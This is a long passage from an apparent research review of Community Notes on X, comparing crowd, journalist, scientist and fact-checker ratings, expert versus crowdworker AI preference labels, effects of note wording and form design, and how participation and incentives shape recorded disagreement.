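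The average rating from 15 lay raters correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists' average but only 0.72 with the scientists'. Adding ten more lay raters didn't improve the match with the scientists. However, the scientists also agreed less among themselves. Each scientist's ratings correlated at 0.62 to 0.72 with those of the other two, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 among the journalists. The crowd therefore matched the scientists about as well as the scientists matched each other. Each expert group had only three people, so one unusual rater could have changed these figures noticeably.

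The experts explained 147 of their ratings. Journalists most often mentioned the publication's reputation, while scientists most often mentioned the evidence in the article. Scientists also cited accuracy more than journalists did, and sometimes relied on their own research experience. All three journalists gave one BBC article five out of five, and all three scientists gave it three. One scientist objected that "hothouse" in the headline suggested runaway warming, which is impossible on Earth. The scientists rated a Daily Wire report on an academic study an average of 1.67 points higher than the journalists did. The journalists marked it down for the outlet's record and its lack of original reporting.

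A layperson can recognise the BBC without knowing any climate science, which may be why the crowd's ratings were closer to the journalists'. More research would not necessarily make the two expert groups agree, since a journalist could accept the objection to "hothouse" and still consider the BBC highly credible.

Birdwatch raters and journalists also disagreed about sources. Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, compared raters' opinions of the sources in 656 notes with scores from journalists at NewsGuard. In 238 notes, the journalists scored the sources highly but most raters did not mark them as high-quality. One of these notes cited PolitiFact and the Associated Press to show that Joe Biden was president, and 12 of its 14 raters did not mark its sources as high-quality.

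Saeed and colleagues see this as a sign of partisanship, but distrust of the press would produce the same result. The data may also overstate the rejection, since some raters may have ignored the box for good sources. In other notes, raters approved of sources such as the Mayo Clinic and the US Food and Drug Administration, which had low scores because they did not meet all of NewsGuard's requirements.

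### Notes and professional fact-checks

Saeed and colleagues also matched 2,208 tweets that had Birdwatch notes to claims that professionals had checked. They compared the professional verdict with the majority view among note writers on whether the tweet was misleading, so the comparison tests the note writers rather than the people who rated the notes.

Excluding claims that the professionals found uncertain or unverifiable, note writers and professionals agreed on 1,492 tweets and disagreed on 232, and the note writers were evenly split on another 69. That is 83% agreement, but calling every tweet misleading would have produced 89%, because most of the tweets matched claims that the professionals had rated as not credible. Of the 200 tweets matched to claims that the professionals rated credible or mostly credible, the note writers called 170 misleading.

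In some of those 170 disagreements, both verdicts could be right. After Biden joked about joining the Senate 120 years ago, a fact-checker confirmed that he had said it, while a note writer called a tweet misleading for taking the joke seriously. Other disagreements came from how the researchers matched tweets to fact-checks. For example, they paired a tweet saying that the Parkland school shooting was real with a fact-check of the false claim that a survivor was an actor. The note writer supported the tweet and the fact-checker rejected the conspiracy theory, so the researchers counted two compatible verdicts as a disagreement.

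The agreement is also not fully independent. For most of the matched tweets, the professional fact-check predated the tweet, so the note's author could have looked it up. Mohammadi and colleagues report that about one in twenty notes explicitly cites fact-checking sources. In 129 cases, however, the note came before the fact-check, and the crowd was on average about ten times as fast as the fact-checkers.

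Professionals and crowds also choose different things to check. Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Insights from a Comparative Study on the Variety, Velocity, Veracity, and Viability*, compared a Taiwanese crowdsourced service with two professional sites and found that the crowd focused on different topics and was much faster. A comparison limited to claims both groups checked would miss the difference in topics.

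Audit results depend heavily on which notes are sampled. The 97% accuracy rate for notes on Covid-19 and vaccines can't be compared directly with ISD's approval of 11 out of 25 election notes, because ISD chose the most-rated notes and judged them on more than accuracy. Researchers could test whether raters reject accurate specialist notes by having doctors assess a random mix of published and unpublished vaccine notes, without telling them which were published.

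### Experts and crowdworkers on AI outputs

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets of preferences between AI responses that keep each annotator's answers and identify the experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 comparisons between two responses, judged by a pool of 227 annotators. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair.

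*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that MultiPref's annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In a sample of these disagreements, 38% involved how long or detailed the responses were, 20% involved unclear requests, and only 14% involved errors in the responses. A disagreement could have several causes. These figures combine experts and crowdworkers, so they don't show whether the experts caught more errors.

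*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares experts and crowdworkers directly. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, yet their judgements ranked the six AI models in MultiPref in the same order. This can happen because opposite disagreements cancel out. For example, if the groups disagree on 30 of 100 comparisons between two models, and the experts favour each model in 15 of those 30, both groups give each model the same number of wins.

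The identical rankings also depend on the small number of models. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the order with a probability of 0.86. Even with identical rankings, the two groups' labels could produce different reward models, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons, and the groups differ on 30 of them.

The gap between experts and lay raters is clearer when the task requires professional judgement. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares the two groups' ratings of AI-written emotional support on three qualities called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.

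| Agreement | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Between two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Between the lay average and the expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The study used a different statistic for pairs of lay raters, so small differences between the rows mean little. On Soothe, experts agreed far more with each other than the lay average agreed with the expert average. On Endorse, the lay average appears to do as well as an expert, but mainly because the experts agreed so little with each other.

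These results support a limited inference from news to AI preferences. In both, individual laypeople's ratings are noisy and averaging them helps. But the number of laypeople needed to replace a fact-checker doesn't apply to AI preferences, because a search could settle a factual disagreement between two of the 15 people who replaced three journalists, but not whether a 350-word answer is better than a 50-word one.

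### When expert disagreement sets a ceiling

If a study uses one expert's answers as the key, disagreement among experts limits how well anyone can score. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, the journalists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with each other. If the journalists were equally reliable and their individual errors were unrelated, even ratings that matched their shared view perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.65, or about 0.81, with any one journalist's ratings.

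Disagreement among fact-checkers also limits how well a crowd can score on verdicts. Suppose someone always gave the most common verdict of Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers, and we scored them against one of the three at random. They would match on all of the unanimous articles, two-thirds of those with a two-to-one split and one-third of those with three different verdicts, for a total of about 80%. Since that is the maximum, a crowd that scored 75% would be about five percentage points below it.

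Disagreement among experts limits the accuracy that researchers can measure, and a judgement marked wrong can be closer to the truth than the expert's. Whether researchers can raise this limit depends on why the experts differ. If one of them misread an article, adding more experts will reduce the effect of the mistake. If they use different criteria, their average may represent nobody's view. For the BBC article, the average would be four out of five, a score that none of the six experts gave. The researchers would do better to decide whether to measure the outlet's reliability or the article's scientific accuracy.

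In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgements of conversations and sometimes reasonably disagreed. The study therefore uses the level of agreement among the experts as the benchmark for crowds and language models, instead of treating the expert labels as correct answers.

Crowds also do worse on items that divide experts. When Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers were unanimous, the lay average ranked a true article above one that wasn't true in 90–92% of comparisons. When the fact-checkers disagreed, that fell to 74–78%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that, for some texts, disagreement between language models can help predict whether experts will disagree, though Allen and colleagues thought it impossible to know in advance which articles would divide them. In that study,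 experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, and 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. Attentive non-experts showed a similar drop. If the pattern holds for notes and AI preferences, researchers with a limited budget could use disagreement between models to decide which items need several experts.

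## How much do the wording of a note and the wording of the question change ratings?

A link to a source is associated with a much larger difference in ratings than any other feature of a note's text that researchers have measured. Length, readability and tone are associated with small differences. These are correlations, because the notes researchers compared also differed in subject, author and content. The firmest evidence on wording comes from experiments on the question, in which people labelled the same items differently when researchers changed the layout of a form or the kind of answer it allowed. However, those people were judging tweets or AI outputs, not notes.

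### What raters say they object to

Some of the reasons raters can tick for a verdict concern wording. Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *COMMUNITYNOTES*, gathered the reasons for notes on 104,966 posts from 2021 to 2024, excluding notes without a verdict. The most common favourable reasons were that the note was clear, gave important context and addressed the claim. The paper gives two conflicting lists of the most common complaints: "argumentative or biased" and "missing key points" in one, and "note not needed", "missing key points" and "opinion, speculation or bias" in the other. Missing content and bias appear in both, but the lists don't show whether raters object more often to a note's language or to its existence.

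A ticked reason is also weak evidence of what caused a verdict. In a January 2025 rating that Pettis preserved, the rater marked a note Helpful and ticked every favourable reason then in use except "other": clarity, good sources, important context, a direct answer to the claim and unbiased language. We can't tell which of these qualities mattered. Similarly, someone who dislikes a note's conclusion may tick "argumentative or biased" for a note that a neutral reader would find calm.

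Raters may also understand the reasons differently, because X does not clearly define them. Xing and colleagues trained language models to predict the verdict and the reasons from the text of the post and the note. The best models had an F1 score of about 0.92 on verdicts, but none reached 0.70 on reasons. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions that are correct with the share of true labels it finds. Some of the gap arises because choosing among 18 reasons is harder than choosing between two verdicts. Xing and colleagues also attribute the gap to the lack of clear definitions.

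Researchers could use X's public files to count complaints by the raters' political side, which would help separate objections to a note's tone from political disagreement. If raters on both sides tick "argumentative or biased" for the same note, its language is a plausible cause. If only raters on the side the note embarrasses tick it, they may be objecting to its conclusion.

### Links to sources

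*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. The odds of a Helpful rating (the number of Helpful ratings divided by the number of all other ratings) were 2.33 times as high for notes that linked to an outside source as for notes that didn't. This implies that if half of raters rated a note without a link Helpful, about 70% would give that rating to a comparable note with one.

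The figure describes individual ratings, because Solovev and Pröllochs modelled the share of ratings that were Helpful. Mohammadi and colleagues report it instead as an increase in a note's chance of publication. The share of Helpful ratings is not corrected for the raters' leniency or viewpoint, so a link could increase it by appealing to only one camp, which would raise the note intercept only slightly.

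It is also unclear how much of the difference the link itself causes. About 89% of the notes had a link, so the comparison depends on the 4,700 or so without one, which may be unusual. Some probably argue that the post needs no correction. Mohammadi and colleagues found a cluster of almost 80,000 English notes whose typical words include "nnn", "opinion" and "need". Such notes have less reason to cite anything, and raters who want a correction will reject them with or without a link. The regression has no variable for whether a note argues for or against a correction, so some of the apparent effect of links may come from what the notes argue.

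Authors are another complication, since a careful contributor may both cite sources and write better notes. The published analysis partly adjusts for this by giving each author their own baseline. An earlier version by Solovev and Pröllochs did not, and it also treated a few of the control variables differently. Several estimates changed between the two:

| Feature of the note | Change in odds of a Helpful rating, earlier version | Published version |
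|---|---|---|
| Links to any outside source | 2.70 times as high | 2.33 times as high |
| Longer text | +4.9% | +1.2% |
| More complex text | −3.2% | −3.9% |
| More positive sentiment | +1.8% | No clear difference |
| More biased source, non-political post | −1.3% | −5.6% |
| More biased source, political post | −3.1% | No clear difference |
| Links to scientific literature | −11.8% | +2.7% |

(Except for the two rows about whether a note links to something, each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.)

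The link remains the strongest predictor in both versions. The smaller estimates are much less reliable, and the one for scientific literature changed sign. With millions of ratings, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, but the estimate can still be wrong if the analysis leaves out something important, such as who wrote the note.

The changes matter most for biased sources. Solovev and Pröllochs used bias ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered about half of the links. Overall, a note that cited a highly biased site such as Breitbart was about 10% less likely to be found helpful than one that cited a site with little bias, such as Reuters. They conclude that Community Notes successfully penalises one-sidedness. But in their published model the penalty appears only on non-political posts, and one-sidedness is a greater concern on political ones. *Who Checks the Checkers?*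 (2024) also compared notes by the bias and factual reliability of their sources, and concluded that the algorithm deals effectively with notes that cite poor sources. Both results are correlations, and contributors who cite poor sources may be defending weaker claims.

The kind of source a note cited made a modest difference. Compared with notes with other links, the odds of a Helpful rating were 30% higher for notes citing professional fact-checkers, 19% higher for those citing public authorities, and 9% higher for those citing media outlets. Links to encyclopaedias such as Wikipedia made no clear difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti similarly found that notes citing fact-checkers were published at a higher rate. Both results may reflect clearer evidence rather than the citation itself.

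### Length, readability and tone

Solovev and Pröllochs measured readability with the Gunning fog index, which rises with longer sentences and longer words. As the table shows, a typical increase in complexity went with slightly fewer Helpful ratings, while a typical increase in length went with very slightly more. X limits notes to 280 characters, counting each link as one character, so contributors have little room to vary the length.

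The account that a note corrects predicts the note's ratings much better than the note's length or readability does. The odds of a Helpful rating were 20% lower when the post's author had one standard deviation more followers.

Solovev and Pröllochs found no clear link between a note's sentiment and its ratings. In a 2024 study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, Phillips and colleagues found that raters preferred neutral notes to highly emotional ones. The two studies measured different aspects of tone. Sentiment runs from negative to positive, so an outraged note and a delighted one lie at opposite ends of the scale, although both are emotional. A sober note about a death may have negative sentiment simply because it contains words like "killed". Raters could therefore dislike emotional language without favoring either positive or negative words.

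### When topic looks like tone

Andreou and Sirivianos compared the words used in published notes near the political centre with those used in notes further out. The words most typical of notes near the centre included "scam", "ethereum", "giveaway" and "airdrop". Notes further out more often contained Serbian and French political terms and the names of Israeli news sites. Andreou and Sirivianos attribute the pattern mainly to topic. They did not test wording or tone, so their comparison doesn't show whether rewording a note would make it less divisive.

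The same problem can make tone appear to matter when it doesn't. Suppose X publishes 27% of notes about scams and 7% of notes about immigration, which is close to the real rates, and that tone makes no difference within either topic. Suppose also that 80% of the scam notes are calmly worded, but only 40% of the immigration notes are. If each topic had the same number of notes, X would publish about 20% of the calm notes and 12% of the heated ones, even though rewriting a heated note in a calmer tone would not improve its chance of being published.

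Adjusting for topic helps only if the categories are fine enough. Solovev and Pröllochs's main model distinguishes political posts from all others, and a further analysis uses five broad topics. A "politics" category still groups an uncontroversial correction of an election date with a dispute over deportation.

Comparing several notes on the same post removes more of the other differences between notes. In Xing and colleagues' data, 4,557 posts (4.3%) had both helpful and unhelpful notes. Analysts could check whether the helpful notes had calmer language or better links than the unhelpful ones on the same post. They would still need to compare notes that make the same point, because two notes on one post may rely on different facts or disagree about whether the post is misleading.

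### Rewriting AI-drafted notes

Collaborative notes come closer to this ideal, because the same post receives a series of rewritten notes. X introduced them in February 2026. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The system may then issue a new version, which raters judge afresh. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts.

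A language model classified 10,458 suggestions. About 40% challenged a claim in the note, 21% concerned the programme's rules or whether the post needed a note, 16% asked for more context, and 7% criticised the sources. Only 4% were about wording, grammar or layout, while 5% objected to AI writing notes at all. The rest were mostly personal opinions.

Contributors rarely asked for wording changes, although bias is among the most common complaints they tick. Ticking a box takes less effort than writing a suggestion, so people may write only about what bothers them most. These drafts may also have had fewer tone problems, because X's system discards drafts with an unusual style before anyone rates them.

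When contributors did ask for such edits, the system often made them. It adopted, at least in part, 31% of suggestions about wording or layout and 38% of criticisms of sources, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1% of personal opinions. De and colleagues used another language model to decide whether each new version reflected a suggestion, and told it to answer "no" when in doubt, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

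To find out whether the edits helped, De and colleagues examined 285 rewrites that adopted at least one suggestion and for which they could calculate a note intercept before and after. They adjusted for the starting score and the number of suggestions. Rewrites that adopted a suggestion about wording or layout gained 0.081 more than those that didn't, about a fifth of the 0.40 that a note needs for publication. The gain was about the same for adopted challenges to a claim (0.085) and for adopted comments on the rules or the need for a note (0.086). Requests for context and criticisms of sources showed no clear gain, and whether suggestions contained evidence that others could check made no clear difference.

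These figures are weak evidence that better wording raises ratings, for several reasons:

- Nobody assigned the edits at random. Notes that attract advice on wording may already have sound facts and be easier to improve.
- The wording category is broad. It includes requests for neutral language, but also requests to put the sources on a new line.
- A single rewrite can change several things. One that softens the language may also correct a date.
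- Different people rated the versions. Only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second, so a score can rise because the harshest critics left.
- The system replaces rejected notes more readily than successful ones. Some of those had low scores partly by bad luck, and their scores would tend to rise with a new set of raters even if the text stayed the same.

The result for comments on the rules is another reason for caution about the estimates. Many of these comments just say "note not needed", which gives someone rewriting the note little to act on. If adopting them is associated with as large a gain as adopting wording edits, the estimates may partly reflect the kinds of notes that attract each type of comment.

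De and colleagues also found that the best version of a note scored higher than the first. Some of that gain comes from picking the highest score, because the highest of several uncertain scores will usually exceed the first even if the note hasn't improved. The last version also scored higher than the first. This is better evidence of improvement because the last version wasn't chosen for its score, but changes in who rated the notes could still explain part of the gain.

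A cleaner test would randomly show each rater one of two notes with the same facts and link, one worded neutrally and the other heatedly. Any difference in ratings could then be attributed to the wording, and researchers could check whether it was larger among raters whose side the note corrects. In the nearest experiment that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, more than 800 people took part, and contributors got feedback from a language model while they wrote. Those who received counterarguments were more likely to write better notes. But counterarguments can change a note's facts as well as its tone, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

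### Changing the question

The same note may get different ratings depending on how the form asks for them. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, asked crowdworkers to judge the truthfulness of political statements on scales with three, six and about a hundred levels. On all three scales, the crowd's average judgements broadly followed those of professional fact-checkers. The choice of scale therefore need not change which statements a crowd considers more truthful, but it can change how much people appear to disagree. For example, two people who would rate a statement 45 and 55 out of 100 would give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question.

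Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) found larger effects in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They asked people whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, using five randomly assigned versions of the form. Some people answered both questions on one screen, while others answered them on separate screens, in either order, or answered one question for all the tweets before starting the other. The share of tweets labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, as did the predictions of models trained on each set of labels. Because the versions were assigned at random, these differences were caused by the form.

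Instructions can also affect ratings. When Resnick and colleagues required raters to search for evidence, liberal and conservative judgements of news articles moved closer together, although uneven dropout may explain part of that change.

Similar experiments exist for AI preference labels. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked raters to score individual language-model responses and to choose the better of two responses. The preferences implied by the scores conflicted with the direct choices about 60% of the time. Some of these conflicts can arise because equal scores count as a tie, while a direct choice picks a winner. But a reward model trained on the scores would still learn something different from one trained on the choices.

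Developers can also change the answers deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who compared examples of an agent's behaviour. Rewording the question moved their answers closer to what a chosen mathematical model of preference predicts, and so did training them to follow that model. This makes the labels easier to learn from, but their agreement with the model then partly results from the wording and training.

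There is direct evidence that the form of the question matters for preference labels, but for notes this is an inference from other tasks. The inference is reasonable because "helpful", like "offensive", leaves people room to apply their own standards. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, so figures from hate-speech labels shouldn't be used to correct note ratings. X could measure the effect on note ratings by randomly asking some contributors whether a note is accurate and others whether it is helpful.

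### How changes to the form break long time series

Twitter changed the form at the end of June 2021, but not as an experiment. It added the Somewhat Helpful verdict, dropped the question about agreement and revised the list of reasons at the same time. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the effects of these changes from each other, or from the effects of changes in the notes and the raters.

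Adding the Somewhat Helpful option can by itself make a crowd look less divided. Suppose 60 of 100 raters answer "yes" to the old question and 40 answer "no". On the new form, 15 from each group choose Somewhat Helpful, leaving 45 Helpful ratings and 25 Not Helpful. The share of Helpful ratings falls from 60% to 45%. If Somewhat Helpful counts as 0.5, the average stays at 0.60, but the variance, a common measure of disagreement, falls by almost a third, from 0.24 to 0.165, even though no rater has changed their mind.

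The average can also shift. If 15 of the "yes" group but only five of the "no" group moved to the middle, the average would fall to 0.55. Analysts therefore can't make the two periods comparable just by counting Somewhat Helpful as half. The monthly maps of who rated whom have the same break, because Mohammadi and colleagues could include Somewhat Helpful ratings only from the end of June 2021 onward.

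The reasons are harder to follow over time, because Twitter moved the word "bias" from one option to another. Birdwatch's data guide lists the changes:

| Earlier option | What Twitter did | Nearest current option |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, speculation or bias | Retired it | Opinion or speculation |
| Argumentative or inflammatory | Renamed it | Argumentative or biased |
| None | Added a reason | Unbiased language (favourable) |
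| None | Added a reason | Note not needed |

A rater who found a note calm but slanted would once have ticked "opinion, speculation or bias" but would tick "argumentative or biased" on the current form. A chart of each option over time could therefore show complaints about speculation falling and complaints about argumentative language rising, even if neither the notes nor raters' opinions of them had changed. One of Xing and colleagues' two lists includes "opinion, speculation or bias" among the most common complaints for 2021 to 2024, although Twitter retired that option early in the period. The list may combine the old option with its replacement, or use the wrong name.

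For most questions, the simplest solution is to start the series after the form stabilized. This loses little data, since the early pilot was small. Analysts who need data from the first months can count raters who ticked either of the two related complaints, which reduces the effect of moving "bias" between them. They can't do the same for "note not needed", which had no earlier equivalent.

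## How do participation and incentives shape the disagreement that is recorded?

X's archive holds only the ratings that contributors chose to give, so it is not a representative sample of their opinions. Contributors can skip a note or give the verdict they expect others to give. Depending on the choice, this makes the crowd look more or less divided than it is.

### Which notes people rate

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that 1,408,000 people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026, and that about 605,000 were active in a month. However, ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found that the numbers of ratings and active raters had stayed roughly flat for two years. ISD attributes this to weak incentives, because many notes get few ratings and contributors rarely see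 their efforts make a difference.

Contributors don't see a random selection of notes. The Needs Your Help tab and its alerts favour notes on recent posts that X expects to attract many likes and reposts, according to the Community Notes documentation. They leave out posts by anyone the contributor has blocked. Someone who has blocked a politician probably has strong views on notes about that politician's posts, but the tab won't show them those notes. Contributors are also less likely to rate claims that take more work to research and refute, according to a 2026 study by Wack, Warren and Alam cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues.

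Seeing a note published may encourage people to keep contributing, but the evidence is unclear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time writers whose notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold. Publication raised the chance of writing a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.3 to 23.5, so the true effect could be zero. During a short outage in May 2025, when no notes were visible on X, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many people therefore kept contributing while no notes were visible, although some may not have noticed the outage. The comparison of first-time writers covers only writing, so it doesn't show what keeps people rating.

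### A small minority gives most of the ratings

In the June 2026 data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1% of raters cast 23.1% of all ratings, and the most active 10% cast 61.5%. The top 1% averaged about 4,600 ratings each, compared with about 85 for the least active 90%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone casts the same number of ratings and approaches 1 when one person casts them all, was 0.718.

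Nudo and colleagues found a higher figure, 0.78, in data up to December 2025, probably because they kept the people with very few ratings. Their yearly figure rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023, then settled at 0.79.

Because ratings are concentrated among the most active people, an average over ratings mainly describes them. Suppose the most active tenth of raters submit 60% of the ratings and reject 40% of the notes they rate, while everyone else rejects 20%. The average rejection rate is then 22% across people but 32% across ratings.

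Active raters also keep returning to the same accounts. Nudo and colleagues looked at notes on posts by Republican and Democratic accounts and counted how many different accounts each person's ratings covered. According to their fitted curve, someone with 1,000 ratings has covered about 340 accounts, compared with about 590 if the ratings were spread over accounts at random.

Nudo and colleagues then scored each person with at least 30 of these ratings from −1 (every verdict favoured Democrats) to +1 (every verdict favoured Republicans). Approving a correction of a Republican's post, for example, counted as favouring Democrats. They fitted two clusters to the scores and measured the distance between the cluster centres relative to the spread within each cluster. This distance was 2.80 for the least active tenth of raters and 4.17 for the most active tenth. The most active tenth also leaned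 Republican, although raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic.

Frequent raters probably rate in a more partisan way than occasional raters. The viewpoint factors alone could not establish this, because X's model pulls the factors of people with few ratings towards zero. Nudo and colleagues' score has no such pull and still shows a difference. However, part of the apparent partisanship may come from which notes people choose to rate. Someone who rates only corrections of Republicans and approves them all scores −1, even if they would approve corrections of Democrats just as readily.

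### Removing the most active raters

In a preprint from February 2026, Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the most active raters and left everything else unchanged. Without the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status, and 7,768 rejected notes were no longer rejected. Without the top 10,000, the set of rejected notes overlapped with the original set by only 69%. (The overlap is the number of notes in both sets divided by the number in either.)

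The preprint describes those 10,000 people as about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%. If ratings were as concentrated as in June 2026, this group cast roughly a fifth of them. Deleting a fifth of the ratings at random would also change many statuses, so the 69% doesn't show how much the outcome depends on who these people are. The simulation also let every note change status, whereas X normally locks a note's status after two weeks.

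Roughly one published note in 33 depended on the ratings of just the top ten raters. This means that many notes are close enough to the threshold for one person's decision to rate to matter. It doesn't mean that those notes were bad or that the ten raters acted together.

### Too few raters in some languages

A note can also stay undecided because few contributors read its language. Andreou and Sirivianos examined 1,921 notes in Greek script. These notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% overall.

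To test whether the shortage of ratings explains this gap, Andreou and Sirivianos grouped notes by how many ratings they had. They then averaged the Greek publication rates across the groups, weighting each group by its share of all notes. Suppose X publishes 2% of notes with few ratings and 20% of notes with many, whatever the language. A language with half its notes in each group would have a publication rate of 11%, while one with two-thirds of its notes in the group with many ratings would have a rate of 14%, even though X treats both languages alike. Using the same weights for both languages removes this difference.

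After this adjustment, the Greek rate rises to 11.68%, with a 95% interval from 9.96% to 13.50%, so it is no longer distinguishable from the overall rate.

| Script | Published | Published after equalising rating counts |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Arabic | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Greek | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Japanese | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| All notes | 10.85% | 10.85% |

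A language with few notes can still have a high publication rate. There were only 916 Korean notes, but X published an above-average share of them even before adjusting for the number of ratings. After the adjustment, Hindi was the only one of the ten languages examined that was still below the overall rate, so something other than the number of ratings may be keeping its rate low.

The adjustment may also go too far, because publication attracts ratings. Among notes with 100 to 499 ratings, X published 30.71% of the Greek ones and 17.71% of all notes. This may be because few Greek notes collect 100 ratings unless X publishes them first. Among notes with fewer than 100 ratings, X published a smaller share of Greek notes than of other notes with similar counts.

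An undecided Greek note is therefore weaker evidence of a divided crowd than an undecided note with plenty of ratings. Greek notes also lie closer to the political centre: their average distance from it is 0.279, compared with 0.388 for all notes. The shortage of ratings may explain part of this difference too.

### What happens once a note is public

In Chuai and colleagues' data, 30.2% of published notes later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about health or politics, and less likely if it was about science or the economy.

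To study how publication changes ratings, Chuai and colleagues used an interrupted time series. This method takes the trend before an event as a guide to what would have happened without it. They counted ratings in 15-minute steps for four hours before and four hours after each note appeared, and fitted

outcome = note's baseline + a × time + b × published + c × time since publication.

Here *a* is the earlier trend, *b* is the sudden jump when the note appears, and *c* is the change in the trend afterwards. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% overall on publication, by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared, and by 17.3% for notes that stayed.

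They also compared each rater's rating history with that of the note's author. Like-minded raters gave 26.5% of the ratings in the eight-hour window, and opposed raters gave 7.9%. The table shows the jump in the number of Helpful ratings minus the number of Not Helpful ratings, per 15 minutes.

| Raters | All published notes | Notes that stayed | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | +0.148 | +0.087 | +0.298 |
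| Opposed | −0.032 | −0.011 | −0.083 |

Chuai and colleagues describe this as polarisation after publication. However, the measure is the number of Helpful ratings minus the number of Not Helpful ratings, so it can change just because more people rate. Suppose opposed raters give one Helpful and two Not Helpful ratings before publication, then two Helpful and four Not Helpful afterwards. The difference falls from −1 to −2, although the share who approve is still one-third. The split in the table could therefore arise because more people in both camps rated the note, without anyone judging it more harshly.

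The timing of publication isn't random either. X publishes a note when its score crosses the threshold, which is more likely after a lucky run of favourable ratings, so some scores would fall later even if publication had no effect. Notes disappear because of later ratings, so we should expect those that disappeared to have received more negative ratings after publication.

When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the opposed raters' later ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that a small opposed group plays a substantial part in removing notes. The calculation supports this, but it doesn't show that the group was wrong, because removing critics' ratings would raise a bad note's score too. They suspect ideology because opposed raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality websites, but a note can misrepresent a good source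 or miss the point.

Some of the later ratings come from organised campaigns. Besides the Telegram appeal against the Kennedy note, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other instances in which the same channel or another one urged subscribers to rate notes, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Chuai and colleagues can't separate such campaigns from ordinary partisan disagreement in their data.

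The rules also let raters help remove a published note with little risk to their own helpfulness score. Community Notes documentation explains that this score generally takes into account only ratings made before a note gets its first status. Later ratings still affect whether the note stays up.

### Evidence that rewarding agreement changed ratings

According to Social Media Today, rating a note before it has a status can raise a contributor's Rating Impact, which newcomers must bring up to five before they can write notes. Newcomers who want to write therefore have a reason to guess what the crowd will decide instead of giving their own opinion.

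Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of such guessing after Twitter introduced the score in September 2022, using 1 October as the dividing line. Raters in the smaller viewpoint camp, whom they called the minority, moved closer to the centre (from an average distance of 0.522 to 0.413), and their share of all raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%.

Minority raters also moved away from contentious subjects. Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,052 people who had been active before the change, from 12 weeks before it to 12 weeks after. They compared how the minority's behaviour shifted with how everyone else's did, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The share of the minority's ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the others, though the size of the fall is very uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 14.3 points).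 Minority raters did not give significantly fewer ratings overall, which suggests that they switched subjects instead of losing interest.

However, the list of controversial subjects is debatable. It includes arguments over the footballers Messi and Ronaldo but leaves out climate, one of the most politically divisive subjects in the 2026 ratings.

### Rival explanations

Twitter announced the new score together with plans to admit larger groups of contributors and show notes to more people. At about the same time, it relaxed the rule for giving a note Helpful status, the United States held midterm elections, and Elon Musk bought the company.

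The looser rule could explain another of Alimohammadi and colleagues' results. The share of posts whose first note became Helpful rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial subjects, and from 6.2% to 19.9% on others. Lowering a threshold helps the notes just below it, and notes that divide the camps usually fall well short of it. The gap between the two kinds of subject could therefore have widened without any change in how people rated.

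The looser rule explains the minority's move away from controversial notes less well, because it applied to everyone. It could still have contributed, since publishing more notes changes what people see, and the two camps may have responded differently.

New contributors could explain the fall in the minority's average distance, because the model places people with few ratings near zero. The margins of error that Alimohammadi and colleagues give, 0.177 before and 0.215 after, also overlap widely. In another test, they found that the two camps became less distinct immediately after 1 October. But each week's fit used all the ratings up to that week, so a gradual change in behaviour should have appeared gradually. An influx of new people explains the sudden change at least as well as a change in behaviour does.

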